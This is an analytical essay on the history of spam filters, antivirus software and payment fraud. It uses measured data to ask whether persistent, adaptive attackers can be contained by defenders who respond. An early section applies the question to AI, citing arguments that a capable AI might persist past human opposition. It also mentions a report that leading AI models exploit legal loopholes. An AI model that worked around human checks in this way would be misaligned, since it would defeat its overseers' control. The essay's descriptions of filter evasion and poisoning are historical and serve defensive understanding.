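# What the arms races over spam, malware and fraud show about persistent, adaptive adversaries

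## What is being asked of the history of spam, malware and fraud?

Spam, malware and payment fraud grew along with computer networks. In all three, attackers and defenders have spent decades adapting to each other, leaving a record that is partly numerical. That record is evidence on whether defenders facing a persistent, adaptive opponent tend to win, lose, or contain it only through continual effort.

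Spam is unsolicited bulk email. Spammers use it to advertise, often for counterfeit medicines, or for phishing, which means posing as a trusted firm to obtain the reader's password or bank details. They automate the sending, commonly through a botnet, a network of other people's computers that criminals have secretly taken over. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) describes an automated campaign that reached more than 67,000 users in 42,000 organisations in under three hours. The campaign was a business email compromise, a fraud in which the sender impersonates a colleague or supplier. The companies that run mail services try to stop spammers with filters that sort messages before anyone reads them.

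Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on, by stealing passwords, locking files for ransom or adding the machine to a botnet. Its authors automate both spreading it and producing new variants. Antivirus firms, operating system makers and companies' security staff defend against it with software that scans files, monitors running programs and automatically receives new detection rules.

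Payment fraud means taking money through a card or bank account without any right to it, either by using stolen details or by tricking the owner into paying. Fraudsters use programs to test stolen card numbers in bulk. Banks, card networks and shops use programs that score each payment for risk and hold or decline the suspicious ones. Spam, malware and payment fraud also support one another. A phishing email can install malware, the malware can collect card details, and whoever buys the details can use them to commit fraud.

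### Persistence against a lock and against its owner

Persistence means continuing to pursue the same goal after failures, whether by repeating a method, trying a new one or replacing people whom the defenders have stopped. Psychologists measure a simple form of it with the anagram persistence test, which *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the tests of human motivation. People try to make real words from sets of letters that don't change as they work, and some sets form no word. How long people keep trying indicates how persistent they are.

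Spammers have never had that kind of opponent, and a bicycle lock shows the difference. Someone who has forgotten the code to her own three-digit lock can try all thousand combinations and is certain to open it within an hour or two, because each failure rules one out. Suppose instead that a thief tries the lock while the owner watches from a window and resets the code at random after each attempt. His failures no longer rule anything out, so after a thousand tries his chance of having opened it is about 63%. Those are still good odds for him, but the owner can also add a fourth dial or take the bicycle indoors, and the thief can come back with bolt cutters or steal the bicycle next to it.

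A thief who returns with bolt cutters after a bicycle is locked is an adaptive adversary, an opponent who changes methods in response to what the defender does. In an arms race, each side's improvements prompt the other to improve. If the thief steals the neighbouring bicycle instead, the lock has protected only the first owner. This is called displacement, when a blocked attacker moves to another method, target or channel. A program that resends one message for a year is persistent but not adaptive. Researchers who study AI agents make a similar distinction, and *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* treats persistence and adaptability as separate abilities with separate tests.

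### The dispute

Some arguments that advanced AI is dangerous rest on persistence. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Nate Soares argues that reality is too large and chaotic to plan for completely in advance, so an AI able to finish long projects will be one that "keeps reorienting towards some target no matter what obstacle reality throws in its way". If human opposition is one more obstacle, it seems to follow that a capable enough system will eventually overcome it. Paul Christiano objected in the discussion of Soares's post that adapting to obstacles is not by itself the dangerous property, since if a system pursues whatever its prompt names, its users can redirect it with a different prompt.

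Another reply is that persistent adversaries can still be contained. People have long done so, and mail, banking and the courts still work. Much then depends on how fast defenders can repair the defenses that attackers get through. The essay *Can we rely on law* makes both points. It reports that the leading AI models are exceptionally good at finding legal loopholes and warns that legal systems may close them too slowly, but it is optimistic overall that the law's tools can match the models.

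People who claim that a persistent adversary will succeed "no matter what obstacle" it faces are plainly right about fixed obstacles, such as a lock with a finite number of combinations, because a tireless searcher can try them all. The dispute is about defenders who notice an attack and respond to it. Spam, malware and fraud provide decades of evidence about such contests, although people also disagree about how well human criminals can stand in for AI systems.

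### Four measures

The obvious question about these histories is who won. Bruce Schneier, a writer on computer security, admits in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that people ask him this about the internet all the time and that he can offer only a "hand-wavy answer". The question is hard partly because it combines quantities that can move in opposite directions.

Attempted attacks are the messages that spammers send, the infections that malware authors try and the payments that fraudsters submit, whether or not they work. Spam's share of all email belongs in this category because it reflects the senders' effort and doesn't show how much spam readers see. Leakage is the share of attacks that get past a defence. Harm is what victims lose. The cost of defence is what everyone pays to keep leakage and harm down.

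Take an invented case. Spammers send a mail service 10 million messages in a year and 5% get through. Some years later they send 100 million and 0.2% get through. Delivered attacks are attempts multiplied by leakage:

- 10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000
- 100,000,000 × 0.002 = 200,000

Attempts have risen tenfold, but leakage has fallen from 5% to 0.2%, so users receive 60% fewer attacks. If the mail service reported only that it now blocks 99.8 million attacks a year, up from 9.5 million, most readers would conclude that the problem had got much worse. Leakage figures can mislead too. With ten times the attempts, leakage had to fall below 0.5% before users saw any improvement. A filter that cut it from 5% to 1% would have been five times better, but its users would have received twice as many attacks. The spammer once needed 20 attempts for each delivery and now needs 500. Whether that drives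 him out of business depends on what each attempt costs him.

The number of messages delivered does not determine harm either. If deliveries fall by 60% but each delivered message does two and a half times as much damage on average, because senders choose their victims better, total harm is unchanged. Harm also has to be measured relative to total activity. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a follow-up by Ross Anderson and colleagues to their systematic study of 2012, found that payment fraud had more than doubled in value but fallen slightly as a proportion of all payments, because the payment system had grown. A police force that counts stolen money would correctly report a rise over those seven years, and a bank that counts losses per thousand pounds would correctly report a slight fall.

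*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates what criminals earn from victims' direct losses, society's indirect losses (such as lost trust in online banking) and the cost of defence. It defines the cost to society as the sum of the last three. The cost of defence is the easiest of the four to forget. The paper compares the earnings of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010, about $2.7 million, with worldwide spending on spam prevention, which probably exceeded $1 billion. The spending covers all spam and the earnings only one botnet, but no plausible correction would close the gap. A low figure for harm may therefore mean that an expensive defence is working.

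Anderson and colleagues also count missing an important message, because a filter wrongly classified it as spam, as a cost of defence. That message is a false positive, meaning a legitimate message, program or payment that a defence wrongly treats as an attack. A mail service could bring leakage to zero by delivering no mail, so a leakage figure means little unless false positives are reported with it.

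### What would count as winning

With the four measures in hand, each outcome can have a description that an observer could check.

Attackers win if, over several years, harm keeps rising relative to the activity they prey on, even though defenders keep spending and improving. They also win if people abandon the activity because no affordable defence makes it safe enough. *Is Defense Winning* (2024), a slide deck from CSIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, describes the extreme case, in which even advanced defenders struggle to prevent basic attacks.

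Defenders win if harm falls close to nothing and stays there when they relax their spending. CSIAC describes this extreme as one where adversaries have tremendous difficulty achieving even simple goals against poorly resourced organisations. The slides place computing before about 1970 near it, because the machines stood in locked rooms with mostly trusted staff. The extinction of one method, meaning its near disappearance after a defence makes it useless or unprofitable, is not a victory if the same people earn as much by another. A quiet period is not enough either. Brookings' *How do we know when cyber defenses are working* noted that a small number of successful Russian attacks on Ukrainian networks could mean strong defence, a surprisingly half-hearted offence or some of each. Telling these explanations apart requires a measure of attempted attacks.

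In a stalemate, attacks continue for years, both sides keep spending to hold their position, and losses stay within a limited range as a share of the activity under attack. A stalemate differs from a defender's victory in that losses climb again if the defenders cut their budget.

These definitions ultimately judge success by harm, and not everyone would. In *Are Cyber Defenders Winning?*, Healey and Jain (2025) define winning as a lasting shift of advantage away from attackers, and they look for signs of it in attackers' behaviour and software quality as well as in the consequences. Their own figures on intrusions into organisations show that defenders can appear to be winning by one measure while losses grow. The time firms need to detect and eject an intruder fell from more than 400 days in 2011 to about a dozen. Meanwhile, the median loss per incident has grown roughly fifteenfold since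 2008, and nearly eightfold relative to the firm's revenue. Healey and Jain suggest that this may be because pressure drives out the weakest attackers and leaves fewer but more dangerous ones, so that defenders must keep improving just to stay level, which biologists call the Red Queen effect.

A verdict also has to be clear about which defenders it covers, because an average over large and small companies would hide opposite trends. Since 2008 the largest companies have become a third less likely to suffer an incident and small businesses twice as likely, according to data that Healey and Jain take from the research firm Cyentia.

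### How counts mislead

Most published figures are counts of attacks, and a count depends on how reports are collected. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association with more than 2,200 participating enterprises, collects phishing emails forwarded by members and the public, and web addresses submitted by members. It publishes the number of distinct phishing websites, which it calls attacks, and the number of distinct email subject lines, which it calls campaigns.

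In December 2025, APWG's press release for its third-quarter report (2025) said that email phishing campaigns were declining in number as criminals took up text messages, QR codes and other channels. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025* (2026) seemed to support this, recording a 45% drop in one quarter, from 81,710 campaigns to 45,355. But the report also gave another explanation for the drop, which was that mail systems were blocking users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG because they classified those emails as harmful. The recorded number of campaigns can therefore fall even when criminals are sending as many phishing emails as before.

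APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) and APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) continue the two series.

| Quarter | Email campaigns recorded | Phishing websites recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 81,710 | 892,494 |
| Q4 2025 | 45,355 | 853,244 |
| Q1 2026 | 35,583 | 971,181 |
| Q2 2026 | 83,951 | 1,069,681 |

While campaigns fell by 45%, websites fell by only 4%. In the following quarter, campaigns fell again and websites rose by almost 14%. Like the website count, the Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* shows a much smaller fall than 45%, with reports from its data feeds down by about 8% between August–October 2025 and the three months after. The campaign count then rebounded in the second quarter, and more than half of that quarter's total came from June alone. Perhaps criminals wrote many more lures that month,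 or more of the forwarded emails arrived. APWG still names blocked reports as a problem and doesn't estimate how many it loses, so nobody can say how much of the 45% fall was real. The website count is steadier, but missing reports could affect it too, since APWG says it identifies the sites from addresses in reported emails. In its fourth-quarter report, APWG called the campaign count a possible "rough proxy" for the amount of phishing. In its two 2026 reports, it drops that phrase and describes the count only as a measure of variety.

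Even when a recorded fall in attacks is accurate, criminals may have switched to other services or methods. The number of malicious QR codes that the email security firm Mimecast detected fell by 9% in the same quarter, and four of the services that had produced many of them in the previous quarter disappeared from its data. APWG's possible explanations are that those services improved their defences, security firms improved their blocking, or criminals moved on. Other QR services took their place within the quarter. Another APWG member firm was recording growth of 30 to 40% a quarter in text-message fraud, which bypasses email filters.

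Overestimates are just as common. Anderson and colleagues found that the numbers of phishing websites, distinct attackers and types of malware are persistently over-reported, in part because some of the bodies that publish them benefit when the threat looks larger. They thought the exaggeration did practical harm by persuading some police forces that the problem was too large and diffuse to tackle, when a few gangs were behind many of the incidents. Similarly, attempts at business email compromise by wire transfer rose by 136% in the last quarter of 2025, and Fortra, the firm that counted them for APWG, attributes the rise to a single group.

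## Did spam filters defeat the spammers?

Filters took most spam out of people's inboxes without stopping spammers from sending it. Spam made up about 10% of all email in 1998 and as much as 80% by early 2007. Only a small fraction of that spam reached anyone, and for most users it had become a stable annoyance. The security firm Kaspersky (2026) still classified 44.99% of the world's email traffic in 2025 as spam.

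For years, then, attempts rose while leakage stayed low. The two sides got there through a long series of moves and replies.

### Word rules and probabilities

*The History of Digital Spam* (Ferrara, 2019) traces email spam back to 1978, when Digital Equipment Corporation announced a new computer to more than 400 users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Other users treated this as a serious breach of conduct. Disapproval became less effective as the internet grew, so programmers turned to software.

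Filter writers usually began with rules that looked for suspicious features. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing such rules, and at first it was easy. In *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002), he reported that the word "click" alone would have caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. The last few percent were much harder to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they blocked more legitimate mail.

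False positives limit how aggressive any filter can be. In *Spam*, a history of the trade, Brunton (2013) estimates that a spam message that gets past the filter takes about 4.4 seconds of the reader's time. Losing a job offer to the spam folder can do far more harm, so designers let doubtful messages through, and spammers try to write messages that fall into that doubtful range.

Fixed rules also go out of date. Brunton describes an early filter whose designers assumed that junk mail seldom had attachments, usually arrived at night and almost never came from university addresses. Within about a decade, nearly all of these assumptions were wrong. Another filter, SpamAssassin, had a rule against messages dated far in the future. The rule still counted 2010 as far off when that year arrived, so it penalised ordinary mail.

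Graham instead had the filter learn which words were suspicious, using a method called naive Bayes. The user sorts past mail into spam and good mail, and the program counts how often each word appears in each pile. When a new message arrives, the program starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by a factor for each word, based on those counts. The method is "naive" because it treats every word as independent evidence, although words such as "money" and "back" often occur together.

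Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, so that the odds before reading a message are 1 to 1. The message contains two words that are each 20 times commoner in spam than in good mail:

- 1 × 20 × 20 = 400

The odds are now 400 to 1 that it is spam, a probability of 99.75%. The spammer responds by adding five innocent words, each 3 times commoner in good mail. Each of them divides the odds by 3:

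- 400 ÷ (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3) = 400 ÷ 243 ≈ 1.6

At 1.6 to 1, the probability is about 62%. Graham's filter blocked messages only above 90%, or 9 to 1, so a filter with his threshold would deliver this one. Four innocent words would have been enough, since 400 ÷ 81 gives odds of about 4.9 to 1. The defender could lower the threshold to 60%, but the filter would then also block every legitimate message that scored 62%.

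Graham reported that his Bayesian filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. Pantel and Lin had already presented a Bayesian filter in 1998, which caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* compares those figures with 99.5% and less than 0.03% for Graham's filter. At those rates, a user of the 1998 filter would have lost one good message in 86, and a user of Graham's fewer than one in 3,000.

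Those results came only from Graham's own mail. He often wrote about the programming language Lisp, which spammers never mentioned, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. Most people use less distinctive vocabulary and sort their mail less carefully.

### Disguised words and added words

Spammers tried misspelling the words that gave them away, but this worked poorly against statistical filters. A misspelt drug name almost never appears in legitimate mail, so after a few examples the filter treats the misspelling as stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling.

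A better trick was to hide the word from the filter but not from the reader. Many emails use HTML, the code behind web pages. Spammers could put an invisible comment in the middle of "free", or replace one of its letters with a numeric code, and the mail program would still display the word normally, even though the filter found only fragments of it in the code.

In 2003, 5% of the spam sent to Hotmail, Microsoft's webmail service, used numeric codes for letters, according to Hotmail staff. This trick was easy to detect because legitimate senders rarely encode an ordinary "e", and its share fell to 0% by 2004, after Hotmail and others began detecting it. Over the same period, the share of spam that split words with comments or other tags rose from 7% to 15%, as this can be done in many ways, some of them hard to detect. Spammers also combined more tricks, with the average spam message to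 Hotmail using 1.33 evasion techniques in 2003 and 1.73 a year later, according to conference notes kept by Apache, the foundation behind SpamAssassin.

Fooling a filter by adding innocent words, as in the example above, was harder than the arithmetic suggests. Most words drawn at random from a dictionary are so rare that the filter has no evidence about them, so they don't change the odds. Spammers therefore took passages from novels, which contain words that people use. Brunton traces one two-sentence message to four sources, including Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World* and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*.

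Adding common words to spam may not get it past a filter, because those words are common in spam too. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) recounts experiments by Lowd and Meek in which neither random nor common words got spam past a naive Bayes filter. Words chosen because they are typical of legitimate mail did much better. An attacker who got no feedback from the filter could deliver half of the previously blocked spam by adding 150 or fewer of these words. An attacker who could send test messages and see which arrived needed only 30, because he could learn which words that particular filter associated with legitimate mail.

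The added text could also do damage after the message was caught. When a user marks such a message as spam, the filter treats its innocent words as slightly more suspicious, and may eventually block legitimate mail that uses them. In one test whose results Virus Bulletin examined, a filter trained on such messages did produce more false positives. The researchers who ran the test proposed ignoring common words and giving little weight to any word an attacker could easily guess. An attacker who controls just 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes, a free statistical filter, unusable. This doesn't directly get spam delivered, but users may switch off a filter that keeps blocking their legitimate mail.

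### Blacklists and botnets

Spammers can easily rewrite a message, so defenders looked for something harder to change. They began sharing blacklists of IP addresses, the numbers that identify computers on the internet, and refusing mail from any address that had sent spam. Most lists were updated hourly, but some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address within that hour, then moved to another. Blacklists also blocked some honest senders who had inherited an address with a bad record.

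Greylisting was a defence that needed fewer resources and relied on spammers not being persistent. A mail server turns away the first message from an unfamiliar, dubious source but records the attempt, and it accepts the message if the source tries again. Legitimate mail servers retry automatically. Spammers rarely did, and according to Ferrara greylisting was effective in reducing early spam. However, a spammer can defeat it by sending every message twice.

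Botnets were a more serious response to blacklists. A spammer with thousands of hijacked home computers had thousands of addresses, so blocking any one of them achieved little. Spammers usually rented the computers from specialists rather than hijacking them themselves, and one specialist charged $3 per computer per month.

Botnets also undid the economic argument for filtering. Graham had expected filters to end spam. He put the response rate at 15 per million messages at best, compared with 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, so he thought a further cut would make most spamming unprofitable. Brunton recounts that when Graham was asked whether spammers would just send more, he answered that they "already operate at capacity". A spammer who needs 500 attempts per delivery instead of 20, as in the invented case above, has to send 25 times as many messages to reach the same number of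 people. That would ruin a business that pays for its own servers and connections, but botnets made it feasible by using other people's computers.

Graham was right about some spammers. Companies that saw themselves as legitimate marketers used standard sales language and legally required notices, which filters easily recognised. Brunton argues that filters and new laws together drove these firms out and left the business to criminals, who turned to phishing, card fraud and malware, where one successful message could earn far more than a sale of pills. If he is right, the surviving messages were on average more harmful than the ones filters had eliminated. Healey and Jain describe the same effect when they suggest that pressure on intruders removes the weakest first.

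### Image spam, user feedback and authentication

By 2006 spammers were putting their sales pitch in a picture and adding random, innocuous text to the message. The randomness defeated systems that looked for copies of known spam, and the innocuous wording defeated word-based filters. Software that reads text in pictures was too slow to run on every incoming email.

Spammers first stored the pictures on websites and linked to them, but mail services soon blocked pictures loaded from the web. Spammers then embedded the pictures in the messages. Because millions of messages carried the same picture, filter makers identified spam by matching the pictures. Spammers quickly responded by randomly altering each copy, and some cut the picture into pieces that came together only on the reader's screen.

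How common image spam was depends on whose mail one looks at. Kaspersky named graphical techniques as a distinguishing feature of spam in 2006. Wang, Irani and Pu (2014), in *Is Email Business Dying?*, analysed 5.5 million messages that one collector gathered at decoy addresses between 1998 and 2013. Fewer than 5% contained images in any year. Image spam may have mattered more for the trouble it gave filter makers than for its volume, or spammers may have sent less of it to those addresses. Wang and colleagues suggest that pictures were unattractive to spammers because services such as Gmail hid them until the user chose to see them.

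The defenders' most durable advantage was how quickly large mail services could update their filters. Microsoft's engineers trained their first filter on mail that 20 users had sorted by hand, and didn't update it for many months. Words such as "free" and "money" remained good evidence of spam because few people used filters, so spammers had little reason to adapt. By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message as spam or good mail, and its engineers could train a new filter from scratch on more than a million messages in about an hour. They had also moved from naive Bayes to methods that adjust the weights of all the words together, which could halve the spam that got through.

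Size also helped the spammers, because anyone can open an account at a large mail service, send it test messages until one gets past the filter, and then send that version in bulk. Some spammers watched their test accounts during a campaign and changed the messages when they stopped arriving. Graham had wanted every user to have a separate filter, partly because spammers can't test messages against a filter they can't see. The large services chose a shared filter, which gives up that secrecy but lets one user's complaint protect hundreds of millions of others.

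Sender authentication dealt with a different weakness: ordinary email lets a sender claim any address, so a phisher could pose as a shop that the recipient's filter already trusted. Sender ID, released in 2004, and DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) let the receiving server check that a message comes from the domain it names, the part of the address after the @ sign. At first spammers used Sender ID more than legitimate senders did, because they could register new domains and authenticate mail sent from them.

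That didn't defeat the purpose of authentication, which lets a mail service attach a reputation to a domain and was never meant to stop spam directly. A newly registered domain has no reputation. By early 2007 almost 40% of non-spam email complied with Sender ID. In 2024 Google and Yahoo made authentication a condition for anyone sending their users mail in bulk.

Spammers have since found ways to exploit the good reputation of legitimate senders. Kaspersky describes a 2025 campaign in which they misused OpenAI's feature for inviting colleagues to a team. They put the scam text inside real invitations sent from an OpenAI address, so checking the sender would not reveal a problem.

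### Six generations of one filter

In 2010, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues studied spam and spam filters together in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, whereas most histories of spam examine only the messages. They ran six releases of SpamAssassin, dating from 2002 to 2009, on the same archive of 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. Each release was therefore tested on spam from both before and after it came out.

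SpamAssassin suited the purpose because its developers write a separate rule for each trick. Each rule a message matches adds points to its score, and a message that reaches about 5 points counts as spam. The researchers used only rules about the message itself and switched off the blacklists, because they couldn't reconstruct what those had contained years earlier.

Defenders had to update their rules quickly. By July 2003, the developers had removed 347 of the 655 rules in the October 2002 release and added 283 new ones. Spammers adapted just as quickly. Each release's new rules matched spam best around the time of the release and less and less afterwards. Only the 2009 rules escaped this decline, probably because spammers had not yet had time to react. The developers had built the 2007 release to catch spam that was about to disappear. It was the best of the six releases for more than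 65% of the spam sent in 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam sent in 2007.

Spammers' tricks fared very differently once filters could detect them. Calais Guerra and colleagues compared how common each trick was before and after SpamAssassin began to detect it. Following Pu and Webb's earlier study, they distinguished extinction, in which spammers stop using a trick, from coexistence, in which spammers keep using it even though filters detect it.

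| Feature of the message | Share of spam before detection | Share after detection |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line entirely in capitals | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer gives a home-connection address as its name | 1% | 7% |

Spammers can easily stop writing in capitals, so it is unsurprising that they did. Of the ten most persistent features listed, five concern the name by which the sending computer introduces itself to the receiving one. These features probably persist because they come from the botnet. A spammer who depends on thousands of hijacked home computers can't easily stop them from looking like home computers. A feature's persistence also doesn't mean that the messages got through. A detected feature adds some points to a message's score, and the spammer can keep it if the rest of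 the message scores low enough.

The before-and-after comparison may overstate the filters' effect. Developers write rules against whatever is common at the time, and anything at its peak is likely to become less common later, whether or not a filter detects it. Some of the extinctions may therefore have had other causes, such as a popular mailing program going out of use. Hotmail's record of the numeric-code trick is better evidence that detection was the cause, since the trick disappeared shortly after detection began, while a similar trick spread that was harder to detect.

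Pu and Webb's totals give an idea of how often spam tricks fall out of use. In *Spam Construction Trends*, Irwin and Friedman repeated Pu and Webb's study on 169,274 spam messages collected in South Africa and compared the two sets of results.

| Pattern over the period | Pu and Webb | Irwin and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 48% | 51% |
| Coexistence | 13% | 31% |
| Complex or highly variable | 39% | 18% |

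Both studies found that about half of the features went extinct, but their other findings mostly differ. The agreement on extinction may be partly a coincidence. Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent their own, and they also used a different version of SpamAssassin. Irwin and Friedman's criteria counted features that were absent throughout as extinct, so some of their 51% may never have been common in that mail.

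### Did spammers progress or rotate?

In the mid-2000s, testers at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations backed by the US government, ran old and new spam filters on old and new email. They found no material difference in performance related to the age of the email. With up-to-date examples to learn from, filters recognised recent spam as well as earlier spam. If spammers had been steadily getting better, the filters should have done worse on the newer mail.

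The same researchers also found that filters trained on the latest spam performed much better than filters trained on spam only a few weeks old. At Hotmail, some techniques had worked well on years of stored mail, but spammers adapted to them within a week of deployment. Stored mail doesn't change in response to a new filter, so a test on it measures how well the filter works before anyone has tried to beat it.

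These findings are compatible if spammers mostly switch to new methods that are no harder for a filter to learn than the old ones. Switching quickly would defeat a filter that stays the same, but one that keeps learning would remain about as accurate. An earlier analysis by Sullivan, which Calais Guerra and colleagues cite, supports this. In a sample of 2,500 messages, 70% of the variation in SpamAssassin features lay along a dimension that stayed constant over time, and only 16% along one that changed. Graham had given a reason to expect this, which is that spam selling something has to sound like a sales pitch.

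The 2010 study also contains direct signs of rotation. The researchers grouped messages by which releases caught them. In one group, 11% of the total, even the best release caught only a third of the messages. Most of these messages were from the archive's earliest years, before the oldest release in the study. The researchers think a still earlier filter had nearly eliminated this kind of spam, and that the developers then dropped the rules against it as unnecessary. In the last years of the archive, the group was growing slightly again. The kind of spam that the 2007 release had caught best also increased in 2010, when newer releases were worse at detecting it. Defenders who drop an old defence to save effort may therefore have to rebuild it.

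Old methods also survive for a less strategic reason. Spammers are many separate people, and some adapt slowly or not at all. In 2010 the newest release worked best on 60% of the spam, but the 2007 release worked best on more than 15%, which the researchers attributed partly to senders still using outdated mailing software. A filter designed only for the latest tricks may therefore let older kinds of spam through.

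Old tricks keep returning. Kaspersky reports that a phishing scheme based on calendar invitations, first seen in the late 2010s, reappeared in 2025, targeting company employees.

Spammers also changed in ways that rotation doesn't explain. Botnets gave them new sending capacity, and the move from advertising to phishing increased the harm a delivered message could do to its reader. Testing a filter on stored messages measures neither change. Spammers made little lasting progress in writing text that filters can't recognise, but considerably more in sending messages cheaply and profiting from the few that arrived.

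### Volume and leakage up to 2026

Most figures for spam's share of email come from firms that sell filters, and each firm counts only the mail it sees. InternetNews (2004) reported one of the older figures, from the filtering company Brightmail.

| Date | Spam's share of email | Mail covered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | About 10% | All email (estimate) | Wang and colleagues |
| April 2004 | 64% | Brightmail's network | InternetNews |
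| 2006 | 70–80% | Russian internet | Kaspersky |
| 2025 | 44.99% | Global traffic seen by Kaspersky | Kaspersky |

Spam's share of email varies widely even within one network. On the Russian internet in 2006 it was 44.1% on 4 January and 91% on 26 November, so a single day's figure is a poor guide to the trend. After the share fell throughout 2012 to a five-year low, Kaspersky claimed that email spam was a dying business. Wang and colleagues wrote their paper in reply, concluding that spammers were becoming less predictable and that the business was not dying. The 2025 figure suggests that they were right on the second point.

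Spam's fall from 80% to 45% of email is larger than it looks, because the number of spam messages for every legitimate one fell by roughly four-fifths, from four to about 0.8. Filters were only partly responsible, since defenders were also attacking the spammers' botnets and income. The total number of spam messages may have fallen by less than four-fifths, because people and companies may now send much more legitimate mail.

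Figures for how much spam gets past filters are scarcer and come from parties with an interest in them. Ferrara wrote in 2019 that detection by the large mail services was approaching perfection. These services keep their methods secret from competitors and spammers. Cisco, which sells filtering equipment, advertised that its product caught more than 99.9% of spam with fewer than one false positive in a million. Such claims are hard to check from outside, and a company can count only the missed spam that somebody notices and reports.

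Still, a rough calculation suggests that users could be much better off than they were in 2004. Of every 1,000 incoming messages that year, 640 were spam. A filter that caught 92% of them, like the one from 1998, would let through about 51 alongside 360 good messages, so one message in eight in the inbox would be spam. In 2025, 450 of every 1,000 messages were spam. A filter as good as Cisco claims would let through an average of less than half a spam message alongside 550 good ones, or about one message in 1,200. If the true catch rate were only 99%, ten times as much spam would get through, but it would still make up less than 1% of the inbox.

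The contents of the remaining messages matter more than they once did. Kaspersky's users encountered more than 144 million malicious or potentially unwanted email attachments in 2025, 15% more than in 2024. This count has the same weaknesses as any count of attempts, but it shows that senders think the attachments are worth sending. Senders also increasingly use email just to start a conversation that continues by phone or messaging app, where email filters can't scan it.

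Language models, the newest tool for writing spam, can produce a different, fluent message for every recipient. This makes copies of a known message harder to spot and removes the clumsy phrasing that gave many scams away. Roman Dedenok, an anti-spam expert at Kaspersky, says that generative AI has "significantly amplified" the threat by making personalised phishing cheap. He gives no figures for how much spam language models write or how often it gets past filters compared with human-written spam.

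Language models will probably affect filters less than they affect readers. In 2002 Graham predicted that the spam of the future would consist of a bland sentence and a link, because nothing else would get past the filters. A language model can write the bland sentence, but it can't give the linked website or the sending domain a good history, and mail services now judge both. Graham also thought that such messages would sell badly, but that may not be true of messages written by language models. In a 2006 experiment at Indiana University that Ferrara describes, 16% of recipients gave up their login details to a phishing email from an unknown sender, and 72% did so when it appeared to come from a friend. Criminals used to have to spend time on each victim to impersonate a friend convincingly. If software can do this for everyone on a mailing list, a spammer could earn as much as before from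 far fewer delivered messages.

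## Did antivirus software defeat malware?

Antivirus software made many kinds of malware harder to write and quicker to detect, but it did not eliminate malware. Several kinds that had once spread to huge numbers of computers nearly disappeared, probably more because of changes to Windows and Office than because of virus scanners. Criminals continued with other methods, including ransomware.

The contest began in the early 1970s, when a program called Creeper copied itself across ARPANET and displayed a taunting message. *Electronic Pathogens* (May, 2010) counts Reaper, a program that removed Creeper, as the first antivirus program. Viruses reached personal computers in the 1980s on floppy disks. By November 1996, virus writers had produced more than 10,000 viruses for DOS, Microsoft's operating system before Windows, according to *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997).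 Nachenberg worked for Symantec, which sold antivirus software.

### From fixed patterns to simulated computers

A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, so that it runs whenever the user starts one of them. Early viruses made identical copies of themselves, so an antivirus researcher with a sample could look for a sequence of bytes that appeared in every copy of that virus and nowhere else. A fixed pattern like this, used to recognise a known attack, is called a signature. Antivirus scanners searched each program on the computer for the signatures on their lists.

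Searching whole programs for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time. Antivirus firms noticed that almost all viruses were shorter than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of the infected file, so a scanner could find most of them by reading less than 8 kilobytes. Later scanners followed the path the computer would take through the program when the program started, since a virus does nothing until the computer reaches its code.

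Signatures work only against viruses that somebody has already analysed. Bontchev, an antivirus researcher, thought that scanners might be partly responsible for the number of variants, because amateurs could easily alter a virus until a particular scanner missed it. When he wrote, up to 100 new viruses were appearing each month.

More skilled writers encrypted most of the virus, using a different key for each copy. Encrypted code can't run, so each copy also needed a short, unencrypted routine to decode the rest. That routine stayed the same from copy to copy, and antivirus firms took their signatures from it. But some routines had only 10 to 15 distinctive bytes, and a short signature is more likely to match a harmless program by chance. To avoid these false positives, scanners checked each suspected file again by trying to undo the encryption, which was usually simple.

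A polymorphic virus also changes the decoding routine. It carries a program called a mutation engine, which writes a new routine for every copy. All the routines do the same job, but they share no fixed sequence of bytes, and Nachenberg estimated that the more complex engines could produce billions of billions of billions of them. Chen and Robert's *The Evolution of Viruses and Worms* dates the practical problem to 1992, when one virus writer released an engine that others could add to their own viruses. Antivirus firms at first wrote a separate detection program for each engine. Each program could take an expert months to write, and these programs often confused viruses with legitimate software.

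Antivirus developers' better answer was generic decryption. However much the decoding routine varies, it must restore the same virus before the virus can act. So the scanner loads a suspect program into a simulated computer, where it can do no damage, and lets it run. An infected program decodes itself, and the scanner then finds an ordinary signature in the simulated memory.

Nachenberg reported that an elaborate mutation engine took weeks or months to write, whereas a researcher using generic decryption could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours. If the writer spends four working weeks (160 hours) and the researcher two hours, the attacker spends 80 hours for each hour of the defender's. Few defenders have such a favourable offence–defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to prevent it. But this ratio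 leaves out the work of building the simulator and the time every customer's computer spends running it.

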